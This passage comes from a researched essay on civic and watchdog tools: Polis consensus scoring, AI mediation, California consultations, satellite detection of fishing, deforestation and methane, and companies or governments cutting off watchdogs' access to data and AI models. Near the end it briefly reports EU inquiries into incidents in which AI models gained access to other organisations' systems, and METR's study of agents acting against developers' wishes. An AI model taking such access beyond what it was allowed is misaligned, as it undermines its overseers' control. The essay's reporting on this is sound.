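However, a small group can hold a proposal's score down almost like a veto, and a sponsor could create such a group with fake accounts. If 20 fake accounts voted against the notice period and the software treated them as a third group, the score would fall from 0.41 to 0.02. Fake accounts are easy to make unless the organiser adds a login, because Polis usually recognises people only by a browser cookie.

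The ranking also favours demands that take little from anyone. In the example, a few employers largely decide which of the employees' demands counts as common ground. That suits a town looking for a plan everyone can accept, but people who want to take something from a powerful organisation can rarely get its agreement first. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) makes the related criticism that the most widely approved statements may be less relevant ones, so a good measure of consensus should also account for how much an issue matters to the discussion.

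### How the software and the organiser shape the result

The score depends on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose it split the same 100 people into two groups of 50, each with five of the ten people from the smaller group. The tax would then rank first, even though nobody had changed a vote.

| Statement | Supporters out of 100 | Score with groups of 90 and 10 | Score with two groups of 50 |
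|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on automation | 81 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Three months' notice | 62 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Polis groups people by their votes, so its groups wouldn't be this arbitrary, but they are less reliable than they look. Gelauff studied 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each. He could recalculate the number of groups from the final votes in 112 of them, and in 42 of those he got a different number, usually a larger one. Polis updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous groups, so the result depends partly on the order in which people voted. Gelauff doesn't claim his numbers are better, but he could not reproduce the groups Polis had reported.

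About three-quarters of the conversations ended with only two groups. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group is counted in a larger one, where it hardly affects the score. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) adds that Polis draws its map with a method not designed for agree-or-disagree data.

Organisers also have a lot of control. They typically wrote 23 opening statements, and they could reject statements that participants added without the software notifying the participants. Across the conversations Gelauff could classify, organisers rejected about 45% of participants' statements, though a few large conversations push that figure up. Some rejected statements had already received at least ten votes. People had passed on these more often than on similar statements, but had not disagreed with them significantly more. Organisers may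 therefore have been removing unclear statements rather than unwelcome ones, at least among those that anyone saw.

For most of the time since 2018, Polis has shown popular statements more often than unpopular ones. When it chose what to show, a statement that all ten voters agreed with got 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that all ten opposed. Most participants stay for only a few minutes, and where organisers let in many new statements, the typical participant voted on 15% of those available. More than 80% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement, so some agreement is easy to find on Polis.

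### AI as a mediator

Polis chooses among statements people have written, but a language model can write a new one. Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) with a system called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought fair discussion could lead people to agreement. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political or social question. One model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them so that the system could pick the best one. The members criticised that statement and the system revised it.

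The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups that used the AI were less divided afterwards, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not.

The results were mixed for people who held minority views. Successful statements included dissenting views, and the system took the minority's criticisms into account when revising them. But support for the majority's position rose after the discussion, perhaps because the majority had better arguments, or because people gave way to a well-written text that seemed to have the group's approval.

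Models have improved greatly since 2024, but research on whether AI mediation leaves people better off has not kept pace. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay, notes that few studies have measured how well such tools work. A related trial cited by Gelauff compared ways of summarising a Polis conversation. A nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, than by Polis's own. So the choice of summary can affect whose views seem to count, even when the votes are the same.

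*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation rather than replace it. This matters for leverage as well as the quality of discussion. People who meet to argue about a problem may later organise a campaign or a strike together, which is less likely if they each approve an AI-written paragraph from home and never get to know one another.

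### What governments did with the results

Taiwan is the usual example of success. Volunteer programmers built a platform called vTaiwan after a minister asked for a way to discuss national issues online, and it used Polis to consult people on Uber, Airbnb, online alcohol sales and other subjects. Small and colleagues call this the most consequential government use of Polis and say that the software has directly affected legislation. But they helped build Polis. vTaiwan's results also did not bind Taiwan's ministries, and it is hard to know what the ministries would have done about Uber without it.

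Participants could help shape the rules for Uber, but the government had to make the company follow them. In early 2017 Taiwan raised its fines for unlicensed passenger transport. Uber suspended its service for about two months, then returned with licensed rental cars.

California modelled a programme called Engaged California on Taiwan's. Its pilot asked people affected by the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles how to rebuild. According to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, the state invited more than 3,000 people, who submitted 1,289 comments. Experts and generative AI turned the comments into 19 options, and participants cast 3,977 votes on them, or about 209 per option. Burying power lines came first, with 92% average support, though the option's text left out who would pay for it.

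The state promised to work with officials to find actions that responded to the results and to publish those actions (Engaged California's *What we heard*). It kept that promise, but it is hard to tell what the participants changed. The state's first response on power lines was an order to speed up the work, but Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it in March 2025, months before participants voted on the options. Other responses were plans or general recovery measures. Renters may have had more effect. They asked officials not to leave them out, and the county's recovery fund includes direct help with rent.

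Later in 2025 the state asked its own employees how to make government more efficient. More than 1,400 took part over ten weeks, according to ACSS (2026), an organisation that represents some of them. They proposed 2,600 ideas, and the state is acting on some, as the San Francisco Chronicle column *Good news* (2026) reports. But this is a weak test of influence, because an employer that asks for ways to save time already wants to use the answers.

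The third consultation, which opened to all Californians in May 2026, is a better test because it concerned AI, on which companies and citizens often disagree. The state told people that their responses would help shape its next steps (California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*). Over 2,700 people took part. Their strongest demands were to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and set rules for where and how AI can be used safely, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). None of these demands was specifically about jobs, although the state had asked about AI's effect on work.

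Newsom published the report on 13 October and said it would help to guide policy, but it came too late to affect that year's bills. The legislature had finished its session at the start of September, and he had until the end of that month to sign or veto the bills, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session* (2026). The report could still influence next year's laws, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and his successor has made no promise to participants.

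### Whether a visible consensus is hard to ignore

Supporters think these platforms make it harder for governments to ignore the public. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, argues that the fires pilot helped create an expectation that officials will act on what people tell them, and that this expectation grows each time they do. Weinberg works with Carnegie California, which helped develop the programme, but he also says the state needs to recruit a more representative group, give people more time to weigh difficult trade-offs, and show them how officials used their views.

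The objection is that the government chooses the question and the date, and decides whether to ask again. It loses nothing directly by going ahead with what it had already planned. Participants have shown that they agree, but they still need something to withhold if the government ignores them. Mowshowitz had the same doubt about AI tools in general.

A published consensus can give citizens some leverage through elections. Suppose a governor leads her rival by 4 percentage points and wants to let companies use redundancy software that most voters dislike. If opponents of the software think few others care, perhaps 1% of voters will switch to her rival over it, which cuts her lead to 2 points. If a published result shows them that people in every group agree, and 3% switch, she loses. The platform has then made voters' existing threat to remove her more believable. A published consensus would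 have much less effect on a governor who can't stand again or who leads by 20 points.

This also helps explain why it matters who runs the platform. AI companies can consult the public too, and Anthropic has used Polis with about 1,000 American adults to draft principles for a language model. But voters can't remove an AI company, so it risks less by ignoring the result. Its customers could leave, but few would if they had never heard of the consultation.

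Governments could make the results harder to ignore by deciding in advance how they must respond. Weinberg suggests telling participants at the start that their recommendations will form the basis of legislation. A law could go further by requiring the legislature to vote on the most popular recommendation, or by letting citizens sue if the government rejects a recommendation without explaining why. Citizens can already sue when an American agency ignores significant comments on a rule.

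California's legislature has considered a weaker version, the Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), which would make Engaged California a permanent programme from 2027. Legislative leaders and a member of the governor's cabinet would choose the topics, and outside funders would have no say. The state would have to report each year on what had happened to earlier recommendations. This would help journalists and campaigners notice when officials had ignored one, but the bill would not require anyone to adopt a recommendation or give reasons for rejecting it. The programme would run only when the legislature funded it. The Assembly passed the bill in May with 72 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Office of Data and Innovation* (2026). Nobody had registered opposition, perhaps because the bill posed little threat to the companies and agencies that participants might criticise.

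## Does satellite monitoring by outside groups reduce environmental harm?

Environmental groups can often check for harm themselves, while the people who took part in Engaged California depend on the state to report what it did with their recommendations. Satellites pass over most of the planet every few days, and space agencies publish many of the images free, though they could stop. Machine learning lets a small organisation search these images for felled trees, fishing boats and leaking gas wells. Unlike the drivers who had to ask Uber for its records, these groups don't need a logging company's permission to look at a forest from space. They therefore sometimes know more than the authorities, which makes satellite monitoring the strongest case for the idea that better tools can make up for lost leverage.

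Satellite monitoring can reduce environmental harm only after several steps. Software scans the images for signs of harm, such as a new gap in the trees. Someone compares the location with land titles, ship registers or maps of oil wells to work out who is responsible. The monitoring group then alerts a government, a company or local people, and somebody with authority has to visit the site, order a repair or impose a fine.

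AI helps most with scanning satellite images, but most cases may fail at a later step. Suppose software finds 90% of illegal clearings, the group can name the landholder in 60% of those cases, and the authorities act on 10% of the cases with a named landholder. Only 5.4% of illegal clearings then lead to official action. Perfect detection would raise that to 6%, while persuading the authorities to act twice as often would raise it to 10.8%.

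### Finding ships that do not broadcast

Many large ships carry a radio that broadcasts their identity and position, mainly to prevent collisions. Anyone can track these broadcasts, but the rules on who must carry the equipment vary by country and type of ship, and a crew can switch it off. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that monitors fishing, looked for ships that were not broadcasting by comparing the broadcasts with radar images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud, according to Popular Science's *AI and satellite data helped uncover the ocean's 'dark vessels'*.

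A steel ship reflects radar much more strongly than the sea around it, so it shows up as a bright spot in a satellite radar image. Software picks out these spots, and a machine-learning model estimates how long each ship is and whether it is a fishing vessel. The software then matches the spots with ships' position broadcasts, which rarely come at the exact moment of the image. A trawler might report its position at 9:50 and again at 10:10, 4 kilometres further east. In a radar image from 10:00, it should appear about halfway between the two points. If there is a spot of the right size there, the software counts it as the trawler. Radar shows moving ships up to a few hundred metres from their true position, and the software allows for this. Where several ships are close together, it scores the possible pairings and keeps those that fit best. Any spot left over is a ship that wasn't broadcasting,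 or whose signal nobody received.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024) found that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21–30% of transport and energy vessels. The researchers wrote in Common Dreams that they had analysed 2 million gigabytes of images from 2017 to 2021 and 53 billion position reports. Much of the untracked fishing was around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. The tracking data alone had suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing in their waters, when Asia had far more.

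The ranges show how uncertain the estimates are. The model can mistake a cargo ship for a fishing vessel, but moderate misclassification wouldn't change the conclusion. If an area held 1,000 fishing vessels, 75% of them untracked, and 1,000 other ships, 25% of them untracked, a model that misclassified a tenth of each group would put the untracked share of fishing vessels at 70%.

An untracked vessel isn't necessarily breaking the law, since it may not have to broadcast its position or may report it privately to its government. Radar images can help a coastguard decide where to look, but they don't show a ship's name, so prosecuting the owner requires sending a patrol boat or finding other evidence. The study appeared in January 2024, more than two years after its last image, and it didn't test whether exposing the untracked ships reduced illegal fishing.

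### Forest alerts and the people who receive them

Forests are easier to monitor because they don't move. A laboratory at the University of Maryland produces alerts, called GLAD, that flag newly cleared forest in satellite images. Anyone can see them on the website Global Forest Watch or subscribe to emails about a chosen area.

Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics*, studied whether the alerts reduced deforestation in 22 tropical countries. They took a random sample of one-square-kilometre squares of forest and examined separately whether alerts were available for a square and whether anyone had subscribed to them. According to the University of Maryland, they left out subscriptions by academics, by staff of the institute that runs the website, and for areas larger than 100 million hectares. The remaining subscribers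 were more likely to be people who might act on alerts about a particular place.

An earlier draft, *Near Real-Time Forest Monitoring Can Decrease Deforestation*, reported that making alerts available did not significantly change deforestation. In Africa, however, subscriptions to the alerts lowered the probability of deforestation by 18%, for example from 50 in every 1,000 squares to about 41. Elks (2021) reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the benefit came from nine central African countries. The study valued it at between $149 million and $696 million in avoided climate damage. There was no similar effect on other continents, perhaps partly because countries such as Brazil already had their own alert systems.

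The alerts may not account for all of the 18%. A park authority might subscribe to them at the same time as it gets money for more rangers, who would help the forest even without the alerts. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the alerts.

*Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 76 indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. Deforestation alerts already existed there but rarely reached the communities in time. The researchers chose 39 at random for a programme that trained local people as monitors, sent them monthly alerts and paid them to patrol the places where trees had disappeared. Each community then decided how to respond to its monitors' findings.

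A trial in 76 communities tested satellite alerts, training and pay together. According to the Rainforest Foundation, which promotes the approach, deforestation in the communities that received them was 52% lower than in the others in the first year and 21% lower in the second. The reductions were largest where illegal gold mining, logging and coca growing were the most immediate threats. The percentages are imprecise because the trial was small, and it is unclear why the effect shrank. Because the three measures were tested together, the trial can't show how much the satellites added, but they probably helped by showing a few monitors which part of a large forest to visit.

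This is the best evidence that monitoring by outsiders can reduce harm, and the monitors did not wait for a government to act. But they were protecting their own communities' forests, so they had both a right to be there and a reason to go, and they needed continued pay.

### From a methane plume to a repair

Methane causes about a third of today's global warming, and much of it comes from oil and gas equipment that companies could repair. Since 2022 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has run the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which sends governments free alerts about large leaks. UNEP is an intergovernmental body, but like a campaign group, it can report a leak and can't order anyone to fix it.

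The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes the process in *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. Some satellites scan wide areas for high concentrations of methane. Others, with pixels about 30 metres wide, then find the source. An AI model checks every new image for possible plumes, and at least two experts review each plume it flags, considering wind, cloud cover and the site's history. Analysts use maps of oil and gas facilities to identify the likely operator. UNEP usually sends the alert one to seven days after the satellite detects the plume, and publishes the data 30 days later.

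UNEP's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that analysts can process 12 to 15 times more satellite data with AI, which flagged 80–85% of the methane leaks that experts later confirmed. Satellites still miss leaks below about 100 kilograms an hour.

Detecting a methane leak is easier than measuring its size. Analysts estimate the leak rate from the amount of methane in the plume, the plume's length and the wind speed. If a plume 2 kilometres long contains 1,000 kilograms of methane and the wind blows at 3 metres a second, the site is leaking about 5.4 tonnes an hour. If the wind speed was actually 2 metres a second, the leak is only 3.6 tonnes an hour. In a 2024 test in France, 15 teams using aircraft, drones, satellites and ground sensors measured releases of gas without knowing the true amounts. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) reports that most teams detected the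 releases reliably but their estimates of the size varied greatly, partly because of the wind.

Measurements by outsiders can still expose large errors in official figures. In Australia, a UNEP study measured methane from the Hail Creek coal mine by aircraft and found three to eight times as much as the operator had reported, based on a state-wide average. The operator raised its figures in 2025. The Salata Institute's *An audit from orbit* (2026) reports that satellite data suggest some countries also miscount their methane.

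### Who answers the alerts

In November 2024 UNEP reported that 1% of its methane alerts had received a response. The rate rose to 12% in 2025 and 13% by July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). Part of the 2025 increase may come from a change in counting, since UNEP used to send an alert for each plume and now groups plumes by source. UNEP wants countries to investigate and fix 80% of major leaks by 2030, which ten countries now do.

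The response rate depends heavily on who receives the alert. UNEP asks each government to name a contact, and where one exists, nearly a third of sources get a response. The fourteen countries that received alerts but had no contact answered 2% of them. UNEP sends those countries' alerts to their diplomats at UNEP, hoping they will reach an official who can call the company.

| Who received the alert | What they could do about it | Share answered |
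|---|---|---|
| Argentine provinces | Inspect and regulate; they own the oil and gas | 100% |
| Yemen's national oil company | Send its engineers or shut a field | 100% |
| All countries with a contact, 2025 | Varies | Nearly a third |
| Countries with no contact, 2025 | A diplomat may pass it on | 2% |
| Companies in 13 US states alerted by the non-profit Carbon Mapper, 2026 | Repair the leak; pressure from states varies | About half |

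Naming a contact wouldn't by itself bring a reluctant government up to a third, because governments that name one were probably more willing to act already. Argentina and Yemen show more clearly what determines whether a government acts. Argentine provinces own their natural resources, so the officials who receive the alerts can enforce rules against the companies. In Neuquén, an operator said it had been burning off its waste gas, which turns most of the methane into less harmful carbon dioxide. After an alert, inspectors found that it had been releasing the gas unburned. The operator promised repairs, and satellites have since seen a flame at the site and no more plumes.

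Yemen has no methane detectors, but its contact for alerts works for the national oil company, which investigates every alert and has replaced more than 50 leaking valves at one site. When repairs failed elsewhere, the company temporarily shut down fields.

In some countries, a low response rate reflects technical barriers, UNEP said in New Energy World's *More tools launched to get a grip on methane emissions* (2026), so it isn't always a sign of indifference. Some repairs are also slow and expensive. Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, has investigated a persistent leak in the Gulf of Mexico and is still studying how to rebuild the equipment that causes it.

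A response may be only an email explaining the leak. In its 2025 report, UNEP said it had received no response about more than 900 sources, which implies that it had alerted governments to a little over 1,000 and received answers about roughly 120. It documented 19 repairs or other fixes in about the same period, or about one for every 50 sources. The total number of fixes since the system began rose from 25 in that report to 46 in 13 countries by November 2026, according to EcoPortal's *El PNUMA anuncia en la COP31 el bloqueo de 46 grandes fuentes* (2026). That is about 20 new fixes a year, hardly more than the year before.

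The alerts didn't cause all of these fixes. UNEP counts reductions that its system "facilitated or verified", including one from a flare in Libya that strong winds blew out in June 2025. The operator relit it after about four hours, almost certainly before any alert arrived. No study has yet compared leaks that prompted an alert with similar leaks that did not, the kind of comparison the Peruvian trial made for forests.

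Even so, some repairs matter a great deal. The 19 sources had together been leaking 52 tonnes of methane an hour, which would come to about 460,000 tonnes over a full year. That is roughly a tenth of what satellites detected from very large oil and gas leaks worldwide in 2024. The real saving is probably smaller, since some leaks would have ended within the year anyway. The IEA sees no sign yet that total methane emissions from fossil fuels are falling.

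### How companies and landholders avoid the consequences

Some people try to avoid detection by satellites. A fishing crew can turn off its radio, although radar can still detect the ship. For years, the Brazilian government's satellite alerts missed clearings smaller than 25 hectares, and the share of deforestation in small patches grew. Some landholders had probably learned which clearings the alerts missed, though the share would also have grown if inspectors concentrated on large clearings.

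Oil companies could also probably avoid detection by releasing gas only at night, because most of the satellites that UNEP relies on pass over at around noon. UNEP doesn't report catching anyone doing this, but its system isn't well suited to detecting it.

Companies can also try to change the law so that they are protected even when a leak is public. Colman, Weise and Schonhardt (2026), in *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*, cite a study in Nature that found satellites detect methane leaks with 92–100% accuracy on clear days. In October 2026 two of Carbon Mapper's satellites spotted a plume from Texas oil and gas fields within two days of each other. Later that month President Trump told a rally in the state that he was ending the previous government's methane rules and that this would save $45 billion. The oil industry's main lobby group praised the plan.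 The Environmental Protection Agency is also about to scrap penalties for the largest leaks. California, which uses Carbon Mapper's data, has the only satellite-based methane enforcement system in the United States.

Publicity is the main pressure left on polluters where governments don't enforce rules. UNEP published a list of the world's 50 largest methane sources in 2026, and UCLA Law's *Spotlight on the Top 25 Methane Plumes in 2025* names the worst oil and gas sites. A state-owned producer with few critics at home has little to fear from such a list unless its customers care.

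The EU was about to give such producers a stronger reason to act than an email from the UN, which is easier to ignore than the loss of a large customer. Its new rules would make oil and gas companies monitor and report their methane emissions, as a first step towards curbing imports from the most polluting gas fields. But the war in Iran has caused an energy crisis, and the industry, backed by the Trump administration, campaigned for a delay. The European Commission had said the rules posed no risk to prices or supplies, but in October 2026 it proposed postponing them by a year and letting countries suspend penalties. The European Parliament then voted for a three-year delay.

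## Who can cut off the data and models that independent watchdogs use?

The groups that search satellite images for methane leaks and felled forests don't own the satellites. Most watchdogs, whether journalists, researchers, campaign groups or regulators, similarly get their data, computing power and AI models from companies or governments, sometimes the same ones they want to check. A supplier that dislikes the results may be able to cut them off.

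| What a watchdog needs | Who can withdraw it | How fast | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The platform, satellite company or government agency that holds it | Within days, or after months of notice | Saved copies, records from volunteers, another supplier |
| Computing power | The cloud company, or a government that forbids it to serve the customer | Within hours or days | Another cloud company, or the watchdog's own machines |
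| An AI model | The developer, or a government that controls who may use it | Within days | Another developer's model, or one the watchdog has downloaded |
| Permission to use any of these | The supplier, by changing or enforcing its terms of use | As soon as it closes an account | A law that overrides the terms |

A watchdog can publish more safely if it has a good replacement for the data or models it might lose. Suppose an evaluator expects to carry out ten more assessments at a company, and thinks that publishing an unwelcome finding would raise its chance of losing access by 20 percentage points. By publishing, it would lose two future assessments on average. It might leave the finding out, and nobody outside would know. The known cases of suppliers cutting off watchdogs may therefore understate the problem.

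### Social media and government data

The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. Facebook told the project to stop in October 2020, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. Laura Edelson, who helped run the project, said this also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through it. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official there wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

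Twitter, now X, gave academics free access to large amounts of data until its new owner, Elon Musk, ended it in 2023. Large-scale access then cost about $42,000 a month or more. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, researchers reported cancelling, pausing or changing more than 100 studies.

Meta gave more notice before closing CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. It announced in March 2024 that the tool would close that August, less than three months before the American presidential election. Academics and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, but most news organisations can't. People had five months to save old posts, but those can't show who is spreading a rumour today.

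Governments have also withdrawn data. In February 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency took down EJScreen, a map of the neighbourhoods most exposed to pollution, and volunteers soon put a copy online. A few months later another agency stopped updating its database of disasters that cost at least a billion dollars. Climate Central, a non-profit, hired the scientist who had run the database and restarted it. Both tools could be restored because people outside government already had the data or could rebuild it from other sources.

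### Satellite images of the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them children. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), news organisations used satellite images and videos to show that an American missile was probably responsible. President Trump denied it, but a US military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion.

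By then journalists were losing access to the images. On 9 March Planet Labs, one of their main suppliers, told customers that it would delay new images of the region by 14 days, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. In early April, at the US government's request, it began withholding all images of the region taken since 9 March and expected to continue until the war ended (Al-Monitor, 2026). Another large supplier, Vantor, also restricted access, but said it was following its own policy.

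Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises an opinion piece by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. They point out that the companies have a strong reason to grant the US government's requests because it is their largest customer. The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Planet began restoring images in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but access was still partial in November.

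The government had a serious reason for the restrictions, since officials suspected Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. But Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that the restrictions worked, because Chinese and other companies quickly offered images of the same places. The restrictions may have hurt journalists and aid organisations more than Iran.

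Journalists found a partial substitute. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged structures and items of equipment at 15 American bases. The Post's reporters worked out the locations shown in 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media, then checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Sentinel-2's pixels are at least 10 metres wide, so its images can show that a hangar burned down but rarely what hit it, and reporters still relied on detailed pictures that one side in the war had chosen to publish.

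### Computing power and AI tools

Cloud companies can cut off a customer at once, and a government can make them do it. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. A group with a backup can move ordinary files to another company fairly easily, but one that built its software around a single company's services might need months to switch.

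AI companies can withdraw models just as quickly. In March 2023 OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model that many academic papers had used. The withdrawal would have stopped other researchers from repeating those papers' experiments, but OpenAI kept the model available to researchers after they complained.

For everyday work, one model can usually replace another. A union that uses a chatbot to search old contracts can switch to a competitor in an afternoon, but a regulator that has carefully tested its fraud detection with one model would have to test it again with a new one. Many organisations also rely on the same supplier. In the Cambridge survey of financial firms and regulators, 69% of all respondents used OpenAI's models, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

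No substitute will do, however, if the watchdog wants to examine the model itself.

### Which regulators could test Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations because criminals could use the same abilities. Regulators and banks wanted to test the model to learn what attacks they might face.

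Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Mythos by the time The Decoder reported on it that month. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked to Anthropic about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should have access, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

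The US government also helped decide who could use the model. It intervened on national security grounds after weeks of talks with European banks, Payment Expert (2026) reports. Anthropic agreed instead to brief Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. At the end of May, Bailey said British banks were still waiting to try the model. Anthropic was willing to let them, but the request seemed to be stuck with the US administration, according to Reuters.

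The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing a later version, Mythos 5, in September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations for access lasted five months. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

There were good reasons to limit access to Mythos, but a company and one government decided which other countries' authorities could examine a risk to their own banks. A briefing was a poor substitute for access. Bailey could learn from it only what Anthropic already knew and was willing to share, whereas Britain's institute could look for things Anthropic had missed.

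### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, got much more access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training and interviews with staff, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

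Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

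This makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to check. METR's main published estimate, based on test scores, is a speed-up of about 1.9 times, but other assumptions that mostly fit the data about as well give figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR had further evidence for a figure of about two, but readers mostly have to trust its judgement.

The access still produced a criticism that nobody could have made from public information. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models might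 already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had kept control of its conclusions and the right to say where redactions mattered.

Companies don't always redact this much. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a study of the risk that AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The difference may be that evidence about how to speed up research is more valuable to competitors.

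In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. Evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices on its computers depend on it operationally, even if someone else pays them.

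Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. A government could read the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would legally require the company to share evidence that it can now choose to withhold.

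### A legal right to look

The EU has already created such a duty for very large online platforms and search engines. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access (European Commission, 2025). Researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profit groups, can get data that is already public on the platform. Vetted researchers can also apply to a national regulator for internal data. In both cases the research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections. A union couldn't use Article 40 to examine an employer's redundancy software.

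In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the rule on public data and for two other breaches. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had delayed reviews, set tight quotas and banned researchers from collecting data automatically. Under the decision, platforms can't use high prices to restrict research or ban automated collection in their contracts. That addresses the way X shut researchers out in 2023, but the fine came almost three years later.

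Access to internal data has been slower. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that a team submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application system opened. On 19 February 2026 the team learned that it had failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the regulator wanted more proof that it was independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Small campaign groups would probably find these things even harder to prove. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had yet received any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

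A Commission official said the process was improving, and the Commission met the platforms that month to help launch the first requests. Ireland's regulator, which handles the many platforms based there, can withdraw approved access from researchers who no longer meet the conditions (Mondaq). But a researcher who loses access this way has broken a published rule, whereas Facebook cut off the Ad Observatory because it objected to the project's methods.

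The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce a separate law for AI developers, the AI Act, since August 2026. In October it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had gained access to other organisations' systems, because it found the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The office's powers are much stronger than METR's, since it can fine companies, but it will have to show that they apply.

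### Testing without permission

Some watchdogs can test a company's product from outside, without seeing its files. To find out whether a recruitment website ranks people lower if they have taken sick leave, the payroll clerk's union could create two fake applicants who differ only in their sick leave and compare their rankings. But most websites' terms of use forbid fake accounts.

In 2020 an American court considered a similar plan by researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination. It ruled that breaking the sites' terms for this research would not be a crime under the federal anti-hacking law. The sites could still close the researchers' accounts or sue them. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over its research on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case the next year, but small groups can't easily afford to defend themselves in court,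 even when they win.

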